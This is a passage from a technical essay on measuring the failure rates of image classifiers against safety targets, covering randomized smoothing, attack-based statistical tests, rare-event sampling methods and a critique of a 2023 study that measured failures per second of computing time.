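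The gaps are this small because the developers trained the networks to be easy to verify, which makes them less accurate. At a limit of 8 steps, the standard CIFAR-10 network mislabels 42.8% of unaltered images. RobustBench's record holder mislabels 6.3% of them and has an attack error of 26.3% at the same limit, but it has no certified error figure. An evaluator who wants proofs currently has to use a much less accurate network.

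### Proof by adding noise

Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier *g* from the original classifier *f*, without analysing the network's neurons. To label an image, *g* adds random noise to many copies of it, runs *f* on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise changes each pixel independently and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

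Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy of the image *x* the label *c*, and suppose *p* is above ½. In its one-sided form, the theorem is

*g*(*x* + δ) = *c* for every change δ with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

A share *p* of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0 for *p* = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The form is one-sided because it uses a bound only for the leading label and treats all the remaining probability as belonging to a single other label.

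The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary between two labels. If the image lies at a distance *d* from the boundary, a share Φ(*d*/σ) of its noisy copies falls on the same side as the image. So if that share is *p*, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(*p*). If the image moves by less than this distance, it stays on the same side, and so do more than half of its noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers with the same *p*, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change loses the most votes for the original label. The same distance is therefore safe for every classifier with that *p*, so the theorem needs no assumption about the network.

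Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues choose the likely label with 100 noisy copies and then test it on 100,000 new ones. Suppose *f* gives all 100,000 the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound is the *p* for which such agreement would have a probability of 0.001:

*p* = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is then about 3.81, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95. A million copies that all received the same label would raise the radius only to about 1.09.

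On the scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.95 is about 243 steps. That is enough for the dead pixel that was off by 200 steps, but not for the speck of dust, whose ℓ2 size was 2,000. Spread evenly over the 360,960 pixels of the car's camera, it allows each pixel to change by only 0.4 steps. A larger σ would extend the radius, and Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable. But more noise also costs accuracy, as their results on 500 ImageNet images show:

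| ℓ2 radius | σ | Error without an attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 81% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 56% | 88% |

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier. The original may mislabel some slightly altered images, or even the unaltered one, even if it labels most of the noisy copies correctly. A manufacturer who relies on the theorem therefore has to install the smoothed classifier in the car. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify each ImageNet image using 100 noisy copies, while the car's camera delivers an image every 0.03 seconds.

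The smoothed classifier also returns no label when the vote is too close. This happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. When it does return a label, the chance that the sample produced the wrong winner is up to 0.1%, which is 10,000 times a target of 10⁻⁷. A stricter vote reduces that chance but leaves more images without a label. Raising the confidence of the proofs reduces the radius only slightly. If each proof may be wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁸, 100,000 copies that all agree still give a radius of 0.89.

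### A test for the whole population

A certified error describes only the images that the evaluator checked. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses attacks instead of proofs to obtain a guarantee for all the images the classifier might receive.

Their test has two parameters. The first, α, is the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks. The second, ζ, is the highest acceptable probability of declaring a classifier safe when its true rate is above α. The evaluator attacks a calibration set, which contains *n* images drawn at random from the population and not used in training. If the attack succeeds on a share *R* of them, the test calculates

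*p*-value = min { exp(−*n* · *h*), *e* · P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *nR*) }

where *h* = *R* ln(*R*/α) + (1 − *R*) ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − α)), and Bin(*n*, α) is the number of successes in *n* independent attacks that each succeed with probability α. Both terms limit the probability of seeing so few successes if the true rate were above α. The evaluator repeats the calculation for different settings of the attack, such as the step size and the number of iterations, and keeps the largest *p*-value. The classifier passes if this value is no higher than ζ.

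Feng and colleagues set α to 10% and ζ to 5%, and used 1,000 ImageNet images. By their formula, a classifier passes if no setting of the attack succeeds on more than 80 of those images. Trying every setting would take too long, so they used a search algorithm to look for the one that succeeds on the most images. The formal guarantee then requires a threshold stricter than ζ, by a margin they give only up to an unknown constant.

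The tests covered nine networks, each attacked with PGD and three other methods. Six had ordinary training: a small, medium and large ResNet, and a small, medium and large vision transformer. Larger networks did better than smaller ones of the same type, and the transformers did better than the ResNets. The other three, trained on attacked images, were generally safer than the ordinary networks but less accurate on unaltered images. The results are plotted as *p*-values against perturbation size, so they show the strength of the evidence for the 10% limit rather than how often each network fails.

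The guarantee covers only the attack the evaluator ran, with the listed settings. In the failure-rate bound, PROSAC limits part of *a* but does not limit *m* or *q*. A classifier whose gradients are masked could pass the test with PGD and fail on every image under a better attack.

The test is more lenient than an ordinary attack error because it uses the error rate of the worst single setting, instead of counting an image as an error if any setting fools the classifier. If two settings each fool the classifier on 8% of the images, but on different images, the test's error rate is 8%, although an attacker who tried both would succeed on 16%.

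It also leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. A network that mislabels 40% of unaltered images and another 8% under attack would pass, while one that mislabels 10% and another 12% would fail, although its total error is less than half as high. The evaluator should therefore add the test error before comparing networks, especially if some of them traded accuracy for robustness.

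### What proofs for single images leave open

Feng and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier certification methods, whose guarantees cover only the images checked. But if those images are a random sample, an evaluator can just as easily calculate a confidence bound on the certified error for the whole population. This bound covers every attack within the perturbation set.

The number of images limits how low a failure rate either approach can establish, as it does for a perfect attack. With no successful attacks, the PROSAC formula reduces to the calculation behind the rule of three, (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ ζ. Proving all of 1,000 images safe would still leave the 95% upper bound on the population's worst-case error at 0.3%, and a target of 10⁻⁷ would require 30 million proofs. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and at that rate 30 million proofs would take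 a single graphics card about 105 years.

Real networks are far from that point. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified error of 34.0%, the 10,000 images give a 95% interval from 33.0% to 34.9%. Testing more images would narrow the interval around 34% but not bring it closer to zero.

The target of one failed encounter in 100 requires only 299 proofs, one for each sequence of ten images. But each sequence from the car's camera has 3.6 million pixel values, three times as many as the largest input Ladner and colleagues list for the competition.

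A proof that covers every input that can occur needs no sample. Programs in the competition achieved this for small control systems by checking safety rules over the whole range of possible states. That range is easy to write down because two to six numbers describe a state in those systems, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian.

An image generator offers a partial substitute. In another of the competition's tests, one network draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the drawing. The verification program treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for all inputs within a small range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 such ranges and found errors in 12.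 Such a proof covers every picture the generator can draw within the range, but it applies to the road only if the camera's images are among those pictures.

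## Estimating how often rare errors occur

An attack or a proof may show whether an image has a misclassified version nearby, but a safety target limits how often the classifier errs. Suppose the car's camera adds random noise to every picture. The *local error rate* of a photograph is the probability that the classifier mislabels a noisy copy of it. A photograph can have a misclassified version nearby and still have a local error rate of one in a trillion.

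The simplest way to estimate this rate is to make noisy copies and count the errors. If the rate is *p*, then *N* copies contain *Np* errors on average, and the estimate has a typical relative error of 1/√(*Np*). Seeing one error takes about 1/*p* copies, and getting within 10% of the true rate takes about 100/*p*. For a rate of 10⁻⁸, getting within 10% takes 10 billion copies of a single photograph, or about 12 days at 10,000 images a second.

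Shorter runs usually underestimate the error rate. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the evaluator makes 10,000 copies, 99% of runs find no error and return zero. The other 1% return 10⁻⁴ or more, which is at least a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but an evaluator normally does only one. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, warns that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

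### From the nearest error to a probability

Suppose the noise changes each pixel independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the boundary between the two labels is flat near the photograph, at an ℓ2 distance *d*. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so

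*p* = Φ(−*d*/σ),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a bell curve below *t* standard deviations. This is the half-space formula, since the errors fill the whole space on the far side of the boundary. Randomized smoothing uses the same geometry to get from a probability to a safe distance.

| Local error rate | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1.28σ |
| 10⁻² | 2.33σ |
| 10⁻³ | 3.09σ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72σ |
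| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.20σ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.61σ |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to 10⁻⁸ only requires the boundary to be 2.4 times as far away. A typical noisy copy of a picture from the car's camera is 601σ from the original, which is about 107 times as far as the nearest error even at a rate of 10⁻⁸.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked whether neural networks follow the formula. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the σ at which the classifier mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the error they found was close to the predicted distance of 2.33σ. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one would expect from the error rates in noise. This is good evidence for the formula at 1%, but an evaluator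 using it at 10⁻⁸ has to extrapolate over six orders of magnitude.

The formula fits some networks badly. It was least accurate for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, whose errors were further away than predicted. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training on attacked images made a network more robust to small attacks but less accurate in noise. At σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. An evaluator who ranked these two networks by distance to the nearest error would have put them in the wrong order for accuracy in noise.

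In general, the error rate depends on the shape of the error region as well as its distance. At the same distance, less noise lands in a narrow wedge than in a half-space, and more lands in an error region that lies on many sides. In an extreme case, errors begin 540σ from the camera's picture in every direction. The nearest error is then almost 100 times as far away as the distance in the table for a rate of 10⁻⁸, but the classifier gets practically every noisy copy wrong because the copies lie 601σ from the picture.

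A weak attack also makes the estimated failure rate too low, because it overestimates the distance to the nearest error. If it gives a distance of 5.61σ but the true distance is 10% shorter, the estimated rate is 10⁻⁸ while the true rate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 22 times higher.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary and bounds distances from the noisy copies instead of from the original. If the local error rate *p* is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(*p*) of an error. Therefore, if at least half of the noisy copies have no error within 5.61σ, the local error rate is at most 10⁻⁸.

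An attack cannot prove that there are no errors within a given distance of an image, but a verification program can. If it proves this for a distance of 5.61σ around each of five randomly drawn noisy copies, the evaluator can be more than 95% confident that at least half of all copies have no errors within that distance. Otherwise, the probability of five successes in a row would be below 1 in 32. Plain sampling would need 300 million error-free copies to give the same bound on the error rate. The method works only if the program can handle the network and the classifier has no errors within that distance of the sampled copies. The result applies to only one photograph and one kind of noise.

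### Sampling around the error that an attack found

Importance sampling draws copies from a distribution in which errors are common, and then gives each error a smaller weight to correct for this. With *n* copies, the estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢcᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the classifier mislabels copy *i* and 0 otherwise. The weight *wᵢ* is the probability density of that copy under the real noise divided by its density under the distribution the evaluator used.

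An attack can supply the centre of the new distribution. The evaluator adds the attack's change to the photograph, then adds the random noise. If the boundary is flat and 5.61σ away, and the attack found the nearest point on it, half of these copies are errors instead of one in 100 million. A copy exactly on the boundary has a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and one half a standard deviation beyond it has a weight of about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The average weight, counting zero for every correctly labelled copy, is 10⁻⁸. In this ideal case, about 640 copies give a relative error of 10%, compared with 10 billion for plain sampling.

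The saving depends heavily on how close the attack gets to the nearest error. If it finds a boundary error 2σ to the side of the nearest one, its change to the picture is only 6% longer than necessary, but the weights vary so much that the evaluator needs 63 times as many copies. At 10σ to the side, no computer could draw enough copies. A picture with 360,960 pixels has 360,959 sideways directions, so small deviations in each of them can easily add up to 10σ.

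This may partly explain a limitation that Tit and Furon (2024) acknowledge in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. Their method uses attacks to guide the sampling and gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it relies on the attack being effective and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* instead trains a neural network to choose where to sample, and reports needing 43 times fewer samples than plain testing. This reduction is useful but far from the ideal case.

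Importance sampling can also miss errors entirely. If a second error region lies at the same distance on the opposite side of the photograph, the shifted copies almost never reach it. The estimate is then half the true rate, and evaluators cannot detect the underestimate from the sample. They can reduce this risk by running several attacks aimed at different labels, centring some copies on each error found, and leaving some copies unshifted. The unshifted copies protect only against fairly common errors, since 300,000 of them without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 10⁻⁵.

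### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reach rare errors in stages and don't need an attack. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, uses a score that measures how close the classifier is to a mistake: the output for the strongest wrong label minus the output for the correct one. A score of zero or more counts as an error. With 1,000 copies, it works like this:

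1. Make 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the 100 highest-scoring copies reach. The estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 copies and duplicate the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that takes it below the level. An additional acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to the region above the level.
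5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the probabilities.

Eight levels with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. For a flat boundary, the levels lie at the distances in the table above, so the first stage covers 1.28σ and the last only 0.41σ.

Each level's share has a relative variance of 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The variances of eight levels add up to 0.072, which gives a relative error of √0.072, or about 27%. Plain sampling needs 1.4 billion copies to match that error. The eight levels use only 8 × 1,000 copies, but every small step in stage 4 also runs the network. At 1,000 steps per copy, a setting that Webb and colleagues often used, the total is about 7 million runs, which is still 200 times fewer than plain sampling needs. The 27% assumes that the steps make the duplicated copies independent of one another, which they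 do only approximately.

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 input regions they checked, 172 contained an error. Splitting found an error in each of those 172 and in none of the others. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per region, missed the errors in 8 of those 172. Plain sampling took about three minutes per region, while splitting took about three seconds.

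They then estimated error rates around images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last with a network of about 2 million weights. The results agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for it to measure. Larger images needed more steps. On MNIST, 250 steps per copy gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more. Images from the car's camera have 117 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images.

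If a region contains no errors, the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a threshold (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and return zero. Returning zero does not prove that the region has no errors, because the estimate itself may be wrong.

For example, suppose the noise can reach two error regions. The scores rise towards region A, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Region B has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but the scores around it stay low up to its edge. The first 1,000 copies have only a 0.1% chance of including one from B, so the method almost always follows the rising scores to A. Its estimate is then about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low, and repeated runs would give similar estimates. Webb and colleagues' results varied very little over 30 runs, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it reached every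 region. In the collision task, they could check its accuracy against plain sampling only for rates above about 3 in 10 million.

Every error the method finds is real, so a high estimated failure rate with a narrow confidence interval is good evidence that the classifier misses its safety target, as long as the noise is realistic. A low estimate is weaker evidence that the classifier meets the target, because the method may have missed some errors.

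The method can be checked on a problem with a known answer. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used a linear classifier with error rates set to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². Their version of the method uses the network's gradient to move the copies, and they counted each gradient as two runs of the network. The gradient helped a little at 10⁻⁶, mostly when the number of runs was small, and a great deal at 10⁻¹², where one of the versions without it performed badly. However, a linear classifier has only one error region, so this check cannot show whether a method would miss some regions when there are several.

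An evaluator may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses splitting to build a test of local robustness, with theoretical guarantees for finite samples. The network passes if its estimated failure rate is below a critical level.

### Random changes that lean towards an attack

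Probabilistic robustness is the study of how likely random changes to an image are to cause errors. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) argues that the common practice of inferring this likelihood from an attack's success is generally unjustified. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes per image and counted the image as an error if any of them caused a misclassification. This found errors on far fewer images than attacks of the same size did, except when the changes were large.

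Rossolini then tested changes between random noise and an attack. The procedure draws noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value, adds κ units in the attack's direction, and rescales the result to the attack's size. The change is purely random at κ = 0 and approaches the attack as κ becomes very large. If errors are common at a low κ, the attack has found a broad error region rather than an isolated point.

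He also designed an attack that looks for such broad regions by averaging the gradient over random changes around its current direction. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4 steps, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of the ImageNet images against a ResNet-50. At κ = 19.7, random changes leaning toward the attack's direction caused errors 10.6% of the time. With a limit of 8 steps, the figures were 99.5% and 17.8%.

Rossolini chose κ = 19.7, the fourth root of the number of pixel values, as a level still close to random noise. But pure noise has a component that large in a given direction with a probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁶, far below any practical safety target. For a target of 10⁻⁸ and a flat boundary, only κ up to about 5.6 matters. The measure is a sensible way to compare attacks, but the 10.6% is not an error rate under ordinary noise.

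### Learning from weaker versions

The methods so far start from a given photograph. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead looked for situations in which failures are likely. They tested two agents (programs that choose actions) rather than image classifiers. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell over.

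Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation, such as the shape of the track. The fully trained humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 runs, which gave the predictor too few failures to learn from. They therefore trained the predictor on data from earlier stages of the agent's training, when the agent failed more often. This works if the earlier versions of the agent fail in similar situations to the final one.

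To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator draws situations at random and accepts each situation *x* with probability √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the predicted probability of failure. The evaluator runs the agent only in accepted situations, counting each failure as 1/√*f*(*x*) to correct for the selection and each success as 0. The estimate is the average of these values multiplied by the share of situations accepted. Using the square root minimises the variance if the predictions are right. If the predictions are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still correct on average, but it may vary much more.

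| Median runs needed | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows are for 95% confidence and do not average over several agents. The predictor saved much more in finding a failure (198-fold and 3,100-fold in the median case) than in estimating the failure rate (14-fold and 34-fold). A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

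An evaluator could use the same idea for the pedestrian classifier, where film is cheap and checking labels is expensive. Suppose a predictor trained on earlier versions of the classifier marks 1% of all images as hard. The evaluator labels every hard image but only one in 100 of the easy ones, so about half of the labelled images are hard. If the classifier fails on one hard image in 100,000 and one easy image in a billion, its overall failure rate is about 10⁻⁷. Failures are then about 50 times as common among the labelled images as in a simple random sample.

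But each error on an easy image counts 100 times as much as one on a hard image. If the predictor wrongly scores an unusual coat as easy, the evaluator will probably see no errors on images like it and report a rate that is too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for plain sampling to find.

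### From one photograph to the whole drive

A local error rate describes the noisy copies of one photograph, while a safety target covers all the images in use. To connect them, an evaluator needs the operational profile, simplified here to the share of each kind of scene. The failure rate per image is the sum of these shares multiplied by the average local error rate for each kind. With invented numbers:

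| Scene | Share of images | Average local error rate | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Low sun | 9% | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dark coat at dusk | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The failure rate is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, and 99% of it comes from the rarest scene, dark coats at dusk, so measuring the daylight rate more precisely would waste computing time. If dark coats at dusk make up 2% of the images instead of 1%, the failure rate nearly doubles. The evaluator therefore has to know the share of difficult scenes about as precisely as the error rate within them.

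Zhao and colleagues do a finer version of this calculation in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, using small cells of the image space instead of scenes. There are far more cells than photographs, so the evaluator cannot count how often images fall in each cell and has to estimate the distribution from recorded images. That estimate will be least reliable for rare scenes, which may contribute most of the failures.

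The number of photographs limits how tightly averaging within a scene can bound the failure rate, as it does for attacks and proofs. Even if splitting puts the local error rate of each of 1,000 randomly drawn photographs below 10⁻¹², the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%.

Tit and colleagues (2023) note that some non-robust images dominate the overall failure rate and make it large enough for plain sampling to measure. Errors under noise can also be spread across many images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and tested it with noise of σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had a local error rate of at least 10⁻³, so the average over all images was at least 4 × 10⁻⁴. An evaluator could refute a target of 10⁻⁷ for a network like that under this noise without using a rare-event method.

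### When the noise model is wrong

All these estimates depend on the noise distribution the evaluator assumes, and small rates are very sensitive to it. With a flat boundary at 5.61σ, the local error rate is 10⁻⁸. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 17 times higher. If the standard deviation is right on average but a hot sensor doubles it in one picture in 10,000, those pictures alone add 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the rate. Drawing more samples from the assumed distribution would not reveal either mistake.

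A classifier can have a low error rate under one kind of disturbance and a high one under another. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ of up to 0.1, its accuracy under shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light reaching a sensor, rose from 59.3% to 91.8%, but its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. An evaluator who had estimated only the error rate under noise would have chosen this network even for a car that drives in fog and at dusk, when contrast is low.

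Image processing after the sensor also affects the error rate. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on pictures with strong simulated noise. It labelled 57% of them correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% in the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Noisy copies therefore need to go through the car's own compression, just as attacked images do.

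## The 2023 study that proposed the method, examined

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth attacked classifiers for two collections of small images and concluded that none came close to meeting a safety standard. The conclusion is right, and the classifiers' errors on unaltered images are enough to support it. The attack results don't strengthen it, because Meyers and colleagues report them as failures per second of computing time, which cannot be compared with the failures per hour of operation that a standard limits.

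### Two networks and eight attacks

Meyers and colleagues used a simple network for the MNIST handwritten digits and a modified ResNet for CIFAR-10, taking both designs from public attack challenges. They trained one network for each setting of each defence, making 20 passes through the training images. They then ran every network on the 10,000 unaltered test images and attacked each network on the same 100 of those images.

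The study used eight attacks, each limited to 10 iterations. The fast gradient method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack use the network's gradients. DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two labels lies and moves the image across it. The Pixel and Threshold attacks use an evolutionary search, the Patch attack designs one patch to fool the network on every image, and HopSkipJump uses only the labels the network outputs.

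Some of the defences change the training images or labels, for example by adding noise. Others change the output, for example by rounding the confidence values or withholding uncertain answers. At least one defence, feature squeezing, could hardly have worked as intended. It is meant to remove fine detail by storing each pixel with fewer bits, but it was set to 16 and 32 bits, and the original images have only 8.

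Meyers and colleagues left out detectors and other secondary networks, partly because they read IEC 61508 as requiring every component to meet the standard in isolation. But the standard assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to a whole safety function, so the design can legitimately include a detector. Meyers and colleagues also describe retraining on attacked images as labeling those images "adversarial". The usual method keeps the correct labels and has been the most robust against stronger attacks.

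### The measure and the verdict

The measure at the centre of the study is

failure rate = number of misclassified images ÷ total computing time in seconds.

In his 2025 thesis, Meyers specifies that the time is how long the network takes to label unaltered images, or how long the attack takes to generate attacked ones. The thesis also wrongly equates the failure rate with 1 minus the number of correct predictions per second. If an attack on 100 images takes 50 seconds and succeeds on 80 of them, the failure rate is 80/50 = 1.6 per second, but the thesis's formula gives 1 − 20/50 = 0.6.

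Meyers and colleagues build a three-step test on this measure:

1. Measure the failure rate on unaltered images and under several kinds of attack, chosen to suit the system's safety requirements.
2. Repeat the measurements over a feasible range of settings to get a confidence interval.
3. Reject any model that doesn't consistently meet the limits in their table of safety integrity levels.

The 2023 study suggests running the method like a unit test, a short automatic check that programmers run after every change to their software. An engineer could then trace a problem to one change before anyone installs the network in a car or an MRI scanner.

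Test accuracy was 99.96% on MNIST and 99.83% on CIFAR-10. Meyers and colleagues translate both into roughly 10⁻⁴ failures per second and treat that as the lower end of the range for the true error. The upper end is the failure rate under attack, roughly 10⁻¹ per second for MNIST and 10² for CIFAR-10. DeepFool succeeded on 80% of the samples. Every defence setting lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and no defence helped against all attacks. The limits in their table are far below even 10⁻⁴, so every configuration failed to meet them.

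### One range of numbers in three units

The study's table of limits has one column for on-demand operation and one for continuous operation, both in failures per second. The on-demand column runs from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ at level I to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ at level IV. These are the values IEC 61508 gives per hour for continuous or high-demand use. The standard's on-demand limits are probabilities per demand and are numerically 10,000 times higher.

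The thesis repeats the same four ranges but labels them failures per year. For the strictest level, the upper limit of 10⁻⁸ therefore has three meanings:

| Source | Stated unit | Converted to failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, continuous use | per hour | 10⁻⁸ |
| Meyers and colleagues, on-demand column | per second | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Meyers, thesis | per year | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The last two differ by a factor of 31.5 million, the number of seconds in a year.

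The continuous column is nearly right. Its limit for level IV is 10⁻¹² per second, but the correct conversion is 10⁻⁸ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹². The column appears to use a divisor of 10,000 instead of 3,600, which makes the limits slightly too strict. Elsewhere, Meyers and colleagues attribute a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second for life-threatening situations to ISO 26262. That is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 360 times the hardware target for ASIL D.

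They also treat the levels as grades of acceptability, with I and II "generally considered to be unacceptable". The thesis likewise labels its classes from "unacceptable" (I) to "acceptable" (IV). But a SIL 1 function is acceptable where making the accident 10 to 100 times rarer is enough.

The yearly unit doesn't fit the thesis's definitions either. Meyers calls a failure "frequent" if it happens more than 10⁻³ times a year, and explains this as several times in a person's lifetime. But at 10⁻³ a year, the first failure would take a thousand years on average. An evaluator who needs a limit should take it from the standard.

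### Why computing time is the wrong clock

Suppose an attack takes half a second per image, about the average that Meyers and colleagues report, and succeeds on 80 of 100 images. The 100 images take 50 seconds, so the failure rate is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 per second. The table shows how this rate changes with the computer, the network's speed and the attack. The numbers are invented, except that the Patch attack did take a few milliseconds per image.

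| Set-up | Successful attacks | Computing time | Failures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 50 s | 1.6 |
| Graphics card twice as fast | 80 | 25 s | 3.2 |
| Network ten times slower, same labels | 80 | 500 s | 0.16 |
| 40 iterations instead of 10 | 85 | 200 s | 0.43 |
| One patch for all images | 80 | 0.5 s | 160 |

The first three rows describe a classifier that gives every image the same label. In the fourth row, a stronger attack finds more errors, but the failure rate falls to about a quarter of its earlier value because the attack takes four times as long.

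A faster graphics card in the laboratory doesn't make the car miss more pedestrians, because the car's camera still delivers 30 images a second. The CIFAR-10 result of 10² failures per second also cannot be this car's failure rate, since that would mean more than three failures for every image the camera takes.

Meyers and colleagues noticed most of these effects. They write that more powerful hardware would raise the failure rate without any change to the model, which they take as a sign that extra computing power cannot solve the problem. They also report that the defences reduced the failure rate mainly by taking longer, not by preventing errors. For the Patch attack, they say the rate would go to infinity as the number of images grows, since one patch works for all of them. A classifier cannot fail on more than 100% of its images, so a rate with no upper limit must come from the time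 measurement.

Dividing by time also doesn't remove the need for a large sample, although Meyers and colleagues say it allows a precise measurement with far fewer images. If 100 attacks take 50 seconds, a single success gives a rate of 0.02 per second. For one success to give a rate of 10⁻¹² per second, the attacks would have to run for 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. In practice, a network passes the third step only if no attack succeeds. Even if all 100 attacks failed, up to 3% of all images could still be open to attack, by the rule of three.

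### Test accuracy as the lower end

A test accuracy of 99.96% means 4 errors in 10,000 images, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per image. The error rate per second is the same only if the classifier labels one image a second. At this error rate per image, the car's classifier would make 43 errors an hour.

The measure Meyers and colleagues define gives yet another result. For 4 errors to yield 10⁻⁴ failures per second, the network would have to take 40,000 seconds to classify the 10,000 images, or 4 seconds for each. That can't be right, because an attack runs the network many times and still took only about half a second per image. They seem to have treated the share of images misclassified as a rate per second. For CIFAR-10, where 99.83% accuracy means 17 errors, even that share is closer to 10⁻³ than to 10⁻⁴.

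With the correct calculation, the lower end can exceed the upper end. If the network labels all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in one second, 17 errors give a rate of 17 per second. The attack in the first row of the table above gives 1.6 per second. By this measure, the network would fail about ten times as often on ordinary images as under attack, because labelling an image is quicker than attacking it.

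Comparing shares of images removes that contradiction, but test error is still only an estimate of the failure rate in use. It can be too high or too low, so it isn't a lower bound. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of aeroplanes, cats and eight other kinds of object, whereas most of a car's images might show an empty road in daylight. A classifier that is very accurate on those images could fail less often in use than in the test. Meyers and colleagues justify the lower bound by pointing out that no configuration reliably did better under attack than on unaltered images. That is true of almost any classifier, since attacks are designed to cause errors, and it doesn't account for which images the camera will record.

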